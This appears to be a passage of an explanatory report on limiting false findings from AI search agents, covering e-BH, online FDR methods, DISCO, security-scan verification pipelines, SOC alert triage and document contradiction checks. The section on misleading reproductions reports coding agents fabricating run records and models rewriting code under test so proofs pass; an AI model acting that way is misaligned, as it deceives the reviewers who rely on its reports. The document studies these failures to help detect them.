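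However, e-BH can miss real problems. According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), it often keeps the FDR far below the limit, so it leaves out findings it could have reported without exceeding that limit. The loss can be severe when the evidence comes as a p-value, which must be converted to an e-value. One valid conversion is e = 0.5 ÷ √p. To report a single finding out of 100 at a 10% limit, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs a p-value of 0.001. With this conversion, e-BH needs 0.00000025, 4,000 times smaller. Wang and Ramdas say e-BH will typically find no more than Benjamini-Hochberg if converting a valid p-value is the only way to get an e-value.

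### Findings that arrive in a stream

An agent that monitors a company's logs has to accept or reject each finding before it sees the next one, and it never has a complete list to sort. Online FDR methods handle this by setting each test's threshold based on the results so far.

Alpha-investing treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test that finds nothing reduces the budget, and each discovery adds to it. Suppose the budget starts at 0.09 and each discovery adds 0.1. A test that finds nothing at a p-value threshold of 0.01 subtracts 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or slightly more than 0.01. If the first eight tests at that threshold find nothing, the remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and the agent has to use a stricter threshold. The method controls a close relative of the FDR, roughly the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of all findings.

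LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery", sets the threshold according to the number of tests since the last discovery. For a limit of 10%, one possible threshold for the nth test after a discovery is:

0.05 × 6 ÷ (π² × n²)

The first test has a threshold of 0.03, the second 0.008 and the tenth 0.0003. LORD controls the FDR itself if the p-values are independent.

Both methods work best when discoveries are frequent. If only one item in 1,000 has a problem, LORD will often go hundreds of tests without a discovery. By the thousandth test, the threshold above has fallen to 0.00000003, and a conformal p-value that small would require about 33 million calibration items. Other schedules shrink more slowly, but they must start with stricter thresholds because the total is fixed.

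Duplicates can also weaken the protection. If an agent reports one real problem ten times, alpha-investing adds to its budget ten times, and the agent can use the extra budget on weaker findings. The formal guarantee still holds because the duplicates count as correct findings, but the reviewer gets more false findings for each distinct problem.

Online versions of e-BH also exist and do not require independence. However, the searcher must decide in advance how to divide the budget among future hypotheses. An agent that might test 100 hypotheses and divides the budget equally must use the cutoffs for 100, even if it tests only 25.

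### How DISCO works

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) introduced DISCO, which avoids most of this penalty. DISCO searches for patterns in the behaviour of an AI model, called the target, such as writing longer recipes for a dish in French than in English. A single long French recipe would not establish that pattern, so DISCO has to show that the difference is regular.

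A run goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes a new pattern or returns to one it has already tested.
2. It writes a batch of new prompts to test that pattern and sends them to the target.
3. A statistical test turns the target's answers into a p-value.
4. DISCO converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the pattern's e-value from earlier rounds.
5. If the total reaches a set maximum, or the pattern has used up its allowed number of rounds, DISCO freezes it and the agent can't test it again. The main experiments used a maximum of 50 and a limit of three rounds.
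6. When the agent has used its allowance of prompts, DISCO applies e-BH, with K equal to the number of patterns that the agent actually tested.

Suppose a pattern gets a p-value of 0.01 in each of three rounds. The conversion given earlier turns each p-value into an e-value of 5, and multiplying the three e-values gives 125. If the agent tested 25 patterns and two of them reached 125, e-BH at 10% would report both. With the cutoffs for 100 patterns, it would report neither, because both would need to reach 500.

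Counting the patterns afterwards is risky because the count, K, may depend on the results. An agent might stop proposing patterns as soon as a false one looks convincing. K would then be low in the searches where a low cutoff does the most harm, and the proof of e-BH would fail.

DISCO therefore restricts what the agent sees. When choosing what to test next, the agent can read the wording of earlier patterns, the number of times it tested each one and a rough category for the strength of the evidence. It can't see the target's answers. The freezing rule limits the remaining risk, which the researchers express as:

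FDR ≤ α × A + M × H

M is the largest number of patterns the search could test. H is the chance that a pattern that isn't real reaches the maximum e-value before its rounds run out. A is the average e-value of such a pattern if it stays below the maximum. If M is 100 and H is 0.03%, the second term adds three percentage points to the bound. With a nominal limit of 5%, typical settings gave bounds of 4.6% to 11%, so DISCO may have to run e-BH at a stricter level to guarantee the 5% limit.

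The experiments used a version of the guarantee that DISCO calculates after a run. The researchers expected it to hold with an average probability of about 97%.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. DISCO must follow the freezing rule, with limits set in advance, and the agent must choose patterns using only the permitted information. The p-values must be valid, with a known distribution when a pattern isn't real. Finally, the target's answer to a prompt must not depend on earlier prompts. A model that does not change between prompts meets this condition, but one that remembers previous conversations may not.

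### What DISCO found

The researchers first tested five AI search methods that had no statistical control. Some asked the target about its own behaviour, while others worked through a list of topics or adapted their questions as they went. The agents reported whatever patterns they judged to be real. The methods had overall false discovery rates of 40% to 95%, with rates on individual tasks ranging from 8% to 100%.

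The researchers then added e-BH. Each agent used half its prompts to search and the other half to test the patterns it had found. This lowered the FDR to about the 10% target, but the agents found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

The table compares the most accurate of the five methods, an "investigator" agent that keeps a research log, with DISCO and two similar searches. One of these two searches uses e-BH and sets a maximum number of patterns in advance. The other reports any pattern whose e-value reaches 10, however many it tests. The counts are averages per run.

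| Method | True patterns, text | FDR, text | True patterns, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| e-BH with a preset maximum | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | under 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | under 1% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Any e-value of 10 or more | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than the search with a preset maximum. It also found more than the investigator did without any statistical control, so it more than offset the average loss of true patterns from adding e-BH. But this did not hold on every task. When the task was to find situations in which a model draws accurate mirror images, DISCO found about one true pattern per run, while the investigator alone found more than two.

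Hiding the target's answers did not seem to make the agent find fewer true patterns. On the text tasks, it found 8.9 true patterns per run without seeing the answers or exact e-values, compared with 5.3 for a version that could see them but had a weaker guarantee.

In the last row of the table, ignoring the number of tests worked about as well as DISCO, probably because many of the patterns the agents proposed were real. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, ignoring the number of tests exceeded the FDR limit, while DISCO stayed within it. Exhaustive searches are usually closer to the simulation, because most of what they check contains no anomaly or contradiction.

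Nobody had a list of the targets' real patterns, so the researchers retested every reported pattern with 100 new prompts. They counted a pattern as true if its new p-value was 5% or less, and used a separate statistical estimate for the FDR. A pattern that passes this check may still disappear when someone words the prompts differently.

Even with e-BH, the older methods sometimes exceeded the limit. When the researchers asked an image model directly about its tendency to draw right-handed people, 29% of the patterns that passed e-BH were false by this estimate. The researchers suspect that some of the agents' hypotheses were not valid or testable as written.

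### Getting fresh data

All these methods need to test a hypothesis on data that did not suggest it. An auditor studying an AI model can easily get such data by sending more prompts, but a company checking last year's expense claims has a fixed supply. It could let the agent explore a random half of the claims and test its best ideas on the other half, or wait and test them on next month's claims. Setting data aside makes real problems harder to detect. When He and colleagues reserved three of their ten batches for the search, the final estimates were less precise than if the models had made no adjustments.

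More analysis of the old data is no substitute for new measurements. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in a health survey and another to find none. Both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. Fa and Culjak argue that programmers can test an AI-written program by running it, but testing a claim about nature requires new measurements. By the same reasoning, a suspected software flaw is often easier to check than a suspicious pattern in old records.

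Some findings can't be retested on a second sample. For example, if an agent says that two clauses in a rulebook contradict each other, someone has to check the claim directly, perhaps by looking for a case in which an employee can't obey both.

### Keeping a complete log

The cutoffs in e-BH depend on how many hypotheses the agent tested, including those it abandoned. Suppose an agent tests 100 suspicions, none of them real, but logs only the ten most promising. At a 10% limit, the cutoff for a single finding falls from 1,000 to 100. Each suspicion has up to a 1% chance of producing an e-value of at least 100, so if they are independent, as many as 63% of such searches would report something false.

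Having the software that runs the agent keep the log is safer than relying on the agent's own summary. The log should include the code, because a form with fixed categories can miss important choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) examined 207 of the football referee analyses from Bertran and colleagues' study. A 21-category scheme had no place for 33% of the 1,120 decisions recorded.

Another option is to prevent the agent from using results to choose its tests. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers. The agents that prepared the data could not test the effect being studied, and an agent had to fix the full set of alternative analyses before any agent ran one. Fixing the set in advance makes the number of tests clear, but it stops the agent from following up a surprising result.

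### Making the claim testable

Before a test, the agent has to state what would count as evidence against its claim. For example, "The model writes long summaries" is too vague, while "When asked to summarise a famous novel, the model writes more than 100 words over 20% of the time" specifies the prompts, the measurement and the threshold. DISCO told its agents to write detailed hypotheses and filtered out those that were not specific enough.

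The wording also has to stay fixed once testing begins. If an agent changes "over 100 words" to "over 80 words" after seeing the answers, it has created a new hypothesis, which needs its own log entry and fresh data. A precise claim, such as one about word counts, may be easy to test but of little interest to the reviewer. A claim that a model was evasive might matter more, but people can disagree about what counts as evasive even after reading every answer.

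## Testing a finding before a person sees it

Once a claim is precise enough to test, an agent can test it before a person reads it. This step, called verification, checks findings one at a time, whereas the statistical methods in the last two sections limit the proportion of false findings in a whole list.

The earlier search produced 90 real and 999 false findings, a precision of 8%. A check that passes 95% of the real findings and 5% of the false ones leaves about 86 real and 50 false, so precision rises to 63%. If the check instead passes half of the false findings, about 500 remain and precision rises only to 15%.

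In general, verification multiplies the ratio of real to false findings by:

share of real findings that pass ÷ share of false findings that pass

The stricter check multiplies the ratio by 19 and the weaker one by 1.9. Both keep the same share of real findings, so the difference comes from how often each accepts a mistake.

### The steps in order

A full pipeline has six steps, and each deals with a different fault:

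| Step | What it mainly removes |
|---|---|
| Restate the claim and check its facts | False findings, and reports of intended behaviour |
| Reproduce the problem | False findings |
| Try to refute the claim | False findings, and problems that need unrealistic conditions |
| Merge findings with the same cause | Duplicates |
| Rate the severity | Non-actionable findings |
| Write a short report | Reading time |

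*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts by checking a bug report's facts. One report claimed that Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, broke the rules of the Rust programming language by copying zero bytes from an empty address. The checking agent found the line, then compared two versions of Rust's documentation. The rules had changed and now allowed the copy, so the agent rejected the report without running anything.

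Restating the claim also means establishing what the software is supposed to do. GitHub's security research team, the Security Lab, has its agent list the purpose of each component before looking for flaws. For example, some command-line tools are meant to run any script the user supplies. An attacker who can insert a command into such a tool gains nothing, because they could already run any script. This step might have caught the three findings in curl's Mythos scan that described documented behaviour.

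To reproduce a software bug, an agent writes a proof of concept, which is a script or input that triggers the bug. In Zhao and colleagues' system, one agent writes and runs the proof of concept, and another reruns it and checks whether the result demonstrates the reported bug.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) tested candidate findings with agents whose only task was to disprove them. Some of these agents saw the claim without the arguments for it, so that a persuasive case would not sway them. Over 31 days and seven software targets, the process eliminated about 135 of 171 candidates (79%). Nobody checked how many of the discarded candidates were real, so the share of false findings is unknown.

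Many pipelines check whether a finding can be refuted before checking whether it can be reproduced, because arguing against a finding usually takes less work than building a working test. Merging duplicates matters most when a team pools several runs. The GitHub Security Lab scanned each project about twice, and merging duplicates reduced 139 findings to 91.

A severity rating needs to be challenged separately from the finding itself. Agarwal's refuting agents lowered the rating in eight of the nine cases he measured, and curl's team also corrected OSS Scanner's severity assessment downward.

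The last step, preparing the report, removes no findings but can save the reviewer a lot of work. QEMU is an open-source program that imitates whole computers. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, QEMU developer Bennée (2026) describes a report of nearly 4,000 words that came with its own test program. A maintainer had to read for a while to work out that the receiving copy of QEMU shuts down if someone tampers with the data QEMU sends when it moves a virtual machine. Bennée asks people to cut speculation from AI-written reports, use QEMU's existing test framework and propose a patch, which often explains a bug better than the description.

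### Why a second opinion adds little

Agarwal's agents once agreed on a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They thought an attacker could learn about an encrypted message by sending altered copies and comparing the responses. Ten reviewing agents, including one on a more capable model, all confirmed the flaw. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and tried the attack. The responses that needed to differ for the attack to work were identical, so the attacker would have learned nothing. The reviewers had all made the same wrong assumption about what happens to an altered message.

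*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how shared mistakes affect a chain of checks. In its main example, each check wrongly accepts 30% of errors on average. If the checks err independently, five in a row accept 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of errors. If some errors fool this kind of checker more easily than others, the errors that pass the first check are mostly of that kind, and later checks catch a smaller share of them.

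The next table applies Han's example to the 999 false findings, assuming that all 90 real ones pass every check. In the correlated case, two checks of the same false finding have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | False findings left, independent | Precision | False findings left, correlated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 23% | 300 | 23% |
| 2 | 90 | 50% | 153 | 37% |
| 3 | 27 | 77% | 95 | 49% |
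| 5 | 2 | 97% | 49 | 65% |
| 10 | under 1 | over 99% | 18 | 83% |

Han chose the correlation of 0.3 for illustration, and the correlation between two real models could be higher or lower. A complete blind spot is more damaging. If 5% of the false findings fool every checker of a given kind, about 50 of them survive any number of checks by those checkers, and precision can't exceed 64%.

More checks can make the list worse, because each one may reject real findings. Ten independent checks that each pass 95% of real problems would together pass only about 60%. In another of Han's examples, a single check passes correct answers more than twice as often as wrong ones, yet after enough checks in a row, almost all the remaining answers are wrong. Most correct answers risk rejection at each check, while some wrong ones nearly always pass.

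Tests of real models support the idea that similar checkers share mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more a checker's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Using a different company's model reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on AI verifiers, cites a panel of nine leading models that provided about as much information as two independent votes.

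A better searcher may be harder to check. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), one model rejected 68% of the wrong answers to maths problems when they came from a small, weak model, but only 17% when they came from a much stronger one. The weak model contradicted itself, while the strong one reasoned consistently from an early mistake. The models in that test are old, but the same problem could arise whenever an organisation upgrades its searcher without upgrading its checker.

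A crash that anyone can rerun is evidence that doesn't depend on the agent having understood the code, because the computer runs the code as written. Suppose a reproduction test succeeds for 70% of real findings and 1% of false ones. It leaves 63 real and about 10 false findings, so its precision is 86%, compared with 15% for the weak second opinion. However, the test loses 27 real problems, while the second opinion loses only four or five.

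### MDASH and the 99 reports

Microsoft's vulnerability scanner, MDASH, checks findings by having different models review them and by reproducing the bugs. It uses more than 100 specialised agents, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). One group flags suspicious code. A second group argues for and against each finding, considering whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. MDASH then merges duplicates and, where the type of bug allows, builds and runs an input that triggers the problem. Microsoft uses a separate leading model as an independent critic and treats a finding as more credible if the critic cannot refute it.

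MDASH found all 21 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had planted in a sample device driver, with no false positives in that run. Microsoft had never published the driver, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But the driver had a far higher base rate of vulnerabilities than ordinary software, which makes high precision easier to achieve.

The company also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. It found 27 of the 28 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had confirmed in one component over five years, and all seven in the other. These results measure sensitivity but do not show how many false findings MDASH also reported. Microsoft partly credits the first result to an add-on that builds the special log files needed to trigger flaws in that component. A general-purpose model would not know how to build them.

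GitHub and Microsoft have since tried MDASH on open-source software. GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, or fewer than one report for every 20 findings.

This leaves the maintainers much less to review than the raw list would have. The reduction does not show how accurate MDASH is, though, because a pipeline removes duplicates and minor problems as well as false findings. The best evidence about the 99 would be the maintainers' own verdicts, like those curl published on its 45.

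### GitHub Security Lab's audits

The GitHub Security Lab has published a more detailed breakdown of its own audits. Its agent examined more than 40 open-source projects, most of them web applications with many users. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* gives the number of findings left at each stage:

| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| The model suggests possible issues | 1,003 |
| The model audits each suggestion | 139 |
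| The lab merges duplicates | 91 |
| Researchers reject false findings | 71 |
| Researchers reject low-severity findings | 19 |

The first drop, from 1,003 to 139, is weak evidence about false findings because the suggestions were only guesses about which kinds of flaw a component might have. The lab told the model not to investigate them at that stage. A separate task then audited each suggestion from a fresh start. Each audit had to cite files and line numbers and describe a realistic attack, under instructions that finding nothing was acceptable.

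After the audit and merging, 78% of the findings were real but only 21% were worth reporting, so the researchers spent more effort on minor problems than on false ones. They later added a filter for low-severity findings, which removed about half of them but also a couple that the lab had considered worth reporting. Applying this filter to the 91 findings would leave roughly 63, of which 17 (27%) were worth reporting. The lab preferred a more inclusive setting to avoid missing serious flaws.

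In all 20 false findings, the agent described the code correctly, but something else prevented the attack, such as a protection built into web browsers or an extra login check that the agent had missed. A second model reading only the same code would probably overlook the browser's protection too. The researchers discovered these errors when they tried the attacks and could not make them work.

Trying an attack can also confirm a claim that seems too severe to be true. The agent reported that one version of Rocket.Chat, a messaging application, accepted any password. Its code started a password check but did not wait for the result, and treated the unfinished check as a success. To test this, the researchers had to set up the specific server configuration that used this code and write a program to connect to it. They then logged in with the wrong password.

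The lab still has a person validate every report before it goes to a maintainer. GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli says in an interview, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), that each report includes a clear proof of concept and that the lab tries to handle the work that false positives create itself. Maintainers fix 95% of the problems the lab reports, but this figure reflects more than the accuracy of the reports, because the lab also helps write and test the fixes.

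Manual validation limits how much a team can report. The lab had reported just over 80 vulnerabilities when it published its breakdown. Anthropic still has thousands of unreviewed candidates and says the bottleneck is its human capacity to validate them.

### Agents that triage security alerts

In a security operations centre, which monitors an organisation's computers for attacks, the first level of triage is deciding whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst. An AI agent can do this by searching the logs for related activity. If the agent closes an alert about a real attack, that alert may never be looked at again.

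*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising such an agent. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network and gave each agent the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. All five agents used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so current agents probably perform better.

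The five missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The simplest, which made a few searches and then decided, missed the fewest. Judging from its scores, it still closed 91 attack alerts while raising only about one false alarm, so a team that measured only false alarms would have considered it nearly perfect.

The agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing was wrong. When none of its searches returned any records, the step-by-step agent closed 99% of attack alerts, compared with 30% when at least one search did. An empty result might only mean that the agent searched the wrong computer or the wrong hour.

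When agents were asked to review their own decisions, they introduced more errors than they corrected. One agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of these 95 changes, it had found no new records and had only reinterpreted what it already had. Another agent corrected 25 wrong decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which gives each role to a separate agent. The first gathers evidence and commits to a decision. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The third judges the result and can order more searches. It may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search was thorough enough.

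AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five, but 18.0% of all alerts were attacks, so the extra alerts it passed were almost all real attacks. AIDA may do less well on a new attack, because the researchers designed it after studying failures on these same alerts, and most of the attack alerts came from just two kinds of scanning.

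Real alert queues also contain a much smaller share of attacks. AIDA's figures imply about 12 false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts, a false positive rate of 1.2%. If one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, the same error rates would leave analysts with far fewer alerts to read, but only about 8% of those would be attacks (the precision).

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested another team of agents on investigations from real companies. CORTEX sends each alert to agents that specialise in areas such as unusual logins or password changes, and passes it to an analyst if any of them rates it as serious. Its reported false positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. It used 5.7 times as much text as the single agent and took 3.4 times as long, about two and a half minutes per alert.

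Wei and colleagues do not report the share of attacks that CORTEX missed. The system also classes alerts with insufficient evidence as non-actionable, along with alerts about harmless activity. This could hide attacks in the same way as the empty searches in Tsegai and colleagues' study.

### When a reproduction misleads

An agent told to reproduce a bug has an incentive to make the attempt look successful. Zhao and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes write proofs that do not work or make up the record of a run. Their system reruns proofs independently to catch this. In tests on 12 large programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL, the system rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as standard coding agents and produced 37% more valid proofs for real bugs.

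Rerunning a proof does not help if the proof measures the wrong thing. One of Agarwal's proofs seemed to show that an encryption library leaked secret information, but the proof had detected a value it had calculated itself. In work on smart contracts (programs that manage cryptocurrency), *SmartPoC* (2025) warns that a model can make a proof pass by rewriting part of the contract under test. The SmartPoC system screens proofs for such changes before running them, and experts agreed with about 98% of its confirmations.

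One safeguard is to run the proof on an untouched copy of the software, then again after applying the suggested fix. If the problem still appears in the second run, either the fix or the proof is wrong.

A finding can be reproducible and still never matter in practice. The QEMU report came with a working test, but the test had to corrupt QEMU's own data first. Bennée could not tell whether the bug was critical and expected a specialist would have to decide. An agent could ask who could supply the harmful input and what they would gain, but the answers may depend on how people use the software, which an agent cannot learn from the code alone.

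### Real problems that fail the check

Failure to reproduce a problem is weak evidence that it does not exist. Some flaws appear only on particular hardware or when two operations happen at almost the same moment. One of the critical Windows flaws that MDASH found depends on this kind of timing, and an attacker could exploit it only within a narrow window of time.

Agarwal's reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a library for handling colours in images. They argued that triggering it would take a 174-megabyte file, which an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them and had another agent look for a smaller trigger. The agent found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw was added to the CVE list.

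Zhao and colleagues' search for new bugs began with more than 2,000 reports and ended with 121 bugs, 108 of which developers have confirmed. Nobody knows how many of the other reports were also correct, because the system returns the same result whether a report is false or the system cannot build a valid proof.

It would be better to record claims that a test contradicted separately from claims the agent could not test. A reviewer could safely ignore a contradicted claim, but might still want to see a serious one that the agent could not test. This distinction matters even more for claims that no program can test, such as contradictions between documents.

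### What checking costs

Checking every finding usually costs much less than having a person review them all. Contrast Security estimated that human review costs $36 per finding, so reviewing the 1,089 findings in the worked example would cost about $39,000. The stricter check leaves about 135 findings, which would cost about $4,900 to review, so it saves money if it costs less than about $31 per finding checked. Even the weak check, which leaves 585 findings, saves money if it costs less than about $17 per finding checked.

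Agarwal's campaign cost about $250 in subscription fees, not counting his own time. That time matters because he had to rescue the lcms2 flaw himself. The savings also leave out the harm from real problems that a check discards. The stricter check discards four or five of the 90, and a serious vulnerability among them could cost far more than the $34,000 saved on review.

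## Findings that no test can settle

An agent can check a suspected software flaw by running the code, but it has no such test for a claim that two policies conflict, that a mistake in a paper matters or that a chatbot's answer was deceptive. Someone has to interpret the words, and competent people can disagree.

### What counts as a contradiction

In the simplest contradictions, one sentence denies another. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "Zully donated her kidney" and "Zully never donated her kidney". Rules need a different definition, because they tell people what to do. Sami and colleagues define two clauses as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no single course of action satisfies both.

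For example, in the US Defense Department's personnel policies, one volume ranks people on a reemployment priority list above military spouses. Another requires managers to select a military spouse who is among the best-qualified candidates. If someone on the list and such a spouse apply for the same job, no choice satisfies both volumes.

Other cases are harder, such as two University of South Florida policies that name different forms for reporting discrimination. Sami and colleagues count this as a real contradiction, but an employee could file both forms, or the university may have renamed one. The pair arguably doesn't meet the researchers' own definition of a contradiction, though the policies need revising either way.

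Many differences only look like contradictions. The date and definition examples below are invented, and the others come from the research on policies and Wikipedia:

| Source of the difference | Apparent conflict | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A town has 40,000 residents, or 46,000 | The figures come from different years |
| Scope | Leave rules are strict, or generous | One policy covers temporary staff, the other faculty |
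| Definition | A company has 500 workers, or 620 | Only one figure includes contractors |
| Rounding | A 5-cent fare in 1904 equals $2 in 2023 money, or $1.70 | One article rounded the figure |
| Shared name | Jonathan Browning was born in 1859, or 1805 | They are a son and his father |

Translation can have the same effect. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) describes a conflict between Wikipedia's English and German pages about the painter Benjamin West. The English page lists "The Preservation of St Paul after a Shipwreck at Malta", while the German one lists "St Paul auf der Melite". Melite is an ancient name for Malta, so both titles may refer to the same painting.

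### How an agent compares passages

The agent first splits the documents into clauses or single facts, and a fact can lose its meaning when a model restates it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* describes a test set built from Wikipedia, for which people compared 1,880 extracted facts with their source paragraphs. Only 955 facts remained after this check.

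Next, the agent retrieves passages that might conflict with each item, because there are too many pairs to compare them all. A clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" is hard to match because it doesn't specify which requests. Sami and colleagues' system therefore adds a sentence of context to each clause before searching. With this context, the top 20 results included a correct match for 98% of the contradictions planted in the university's regulations, up from 74%. The system also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the original, and ranks real clauses partly by how closely they resemble it.

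Finally, a model classifies each pair of passages as conflicting, agreeing or containing too little information to tell. Missing information causes many of the errors. In one test from *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the model wrongly flagged 31% of the pairs with too little information, compared with 11% of the pairs that agreed. It detected 67% of real contradictions from Wikipedia. Filtering the pairs by similarity first would have reduced that to about 60%.

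In the local government's policies, showing GPT-5.1 the neighbouring clauses cut its false positives from 29 to five, though the number of planted contradictions it missed rose from 19 to 24 out of 100. Agents that could search for further evidence did worse than a model given five clauses on either side, partly because they found unrelated text that seemed to resolve the conflict. Models given a whole document and asked for every internal contradiction found more than 90% of the planted ones, but their precision was below 14%.

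### How many findings human judges accepted

CLAIRE, the agent in the Wikipedia study, can search repeatedly, look up unfamiliar terms and distinguish people with the same name. The researchers ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts. The table compares the result with those of three other searches:

| Material searched | Findings checked | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten privacy policies | 120 | 18 | 15% |
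| Defense Department personnel policies | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| 700 Wikipedia facts | 44 | 23 | 52% |
| 60 published AI papers | 316 | 263 | 83% |

These figures are weak evidence of which system is best, because the searches differed in base rate, model and standard of proof. The Defense Department result is still a useful warning that high precision on planted contradictions may not carry over to policies without them. GPT-5.1 had a precision of 88% to 94% on the two sets of policies with planted contradictions when it could read the surrounding clauses. In the department's policies, which contained no planted contradictions, only two of the 30 candidates survived a vote by four models and a manual check.

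The Wikipedia result also depends on what the researchers accepted as an inconsistency. In their larger test set of 331 inconsistent facts, 11% involved different definitions of a term and 23% involved numbers that differed by one unit. A stricter judge would probably have rejected some of these.

Researchers made the final judgements in these studies themselves. For the privacy policies, Aryal and colleagues report that their two judges agreed 90% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because most of the findings were false. If each judge had accepted a random 15%, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

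kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Here it would be about 0.6.

Errors in papers are often easier to judge. One paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. In another, GPT-5 found a flawed proof, and a reviewer built a small counterexample showing that the theorem itself was false. Many of the false findings came from misreading the page. For instance, software dropped a square root when converting one PDF to text, and the model then reported the correct formula as wrong.

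Judges agreed less on which errors were serious. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the model considered 76 potentially serious and the human reviewers 86, with 62 on both lists. That gives a kappa of about 0.66. Bianchi and colleagues say the human reviewers also disagreed among themselves, and advise caution with those counts.

Searches of papers also miss many mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the seven planted errors that every system missed were all omissions, where someone had deleted necessary information, leaving no passage to quote.

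Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 AI-written contradictions did not flow naturally in the surrounding text. A model might flag such a sentence because it is awkward, not because it contradicts something, and so could do worse on real documents.

### Reproducing social science with AI

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on finding errors in research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further checks.

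Some teams worked without AI, and others used ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, people could not read the paper, code or data themselves and had to work through ChatGPT.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

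An error was major if it could affect the paper's claims. Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. The differences in the number of minor errors found were not statistically significant.

The number of false errors did not differ significantly between the groups either, but AI-led teams found far fewer real errors, so a similar number of false ones would make up a larger share of their lists. The estimates imply roughly one real error for every false one in AI-led teams and nearly four in human-only teams, but the false-error counts are too uncertain to give these ratios much weight.

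The experiment ran from February to November 2024 and used GPT-4, which dates from March 2023, and GPT-4o, from May 2024. Current agents can do much more without help, so the 37% rate is no longer a good guide to what AI can do. Brodeur and colleagues considered it a lower bound, and thought even this rate could be useful where nobody can afford a human check, which costs an average of about $365 per study in economics.

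A failed reproduction can be a false alarm, whatever the models' age. The organisers had already reproduced all the selected results before the events, with only minor adjustments such as changing file paths. If a journal had treated a failed reproduction as evidence against a paper, all 22 failures by AI-led teams and both failures by human-only teams would have been false alarms.

### Filtering research or directing attention

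Journals and conferences receive more papers than reviewers can read carefully, so they may be tempted to let AI checks decide which ones deserve attention. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) distinguishes two uses of such checks. Integrity filtering checks for basic requirements, such as genuine citations and code that produces the reported numbers. Epistemic filtering judges a paper's scientific value by signs associated with good research, such as a plan registered in advance or a result that holds up under many alternative analyses.

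Hullman accepts integrity filtering but objects to epistemic filtering, because signs such as replication can mislead. A real effect may fail to replicate because the new experiment is too small, and a false one may replicate every time because each experiment repeats the same flaw, such as letting an AI model train on its test questions. Filters also change what researchers do. If reviewers reward preregistration, researchers may avoid exploratory work and put less effort into things that software can't detect, such as better theories.

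Hullman argues that a flag already contains a contested assumption about what matters, in answer to the common view that AI should only raise flags and let people decide how much weight to give them. Busy reviewers tend to rely too much on the information in front of them, and a ranked list influences which papers they examine closely. She also argues that if a tool's developers can't explain what a flag means for a decision, the average reviewer is unlikely to work it out.

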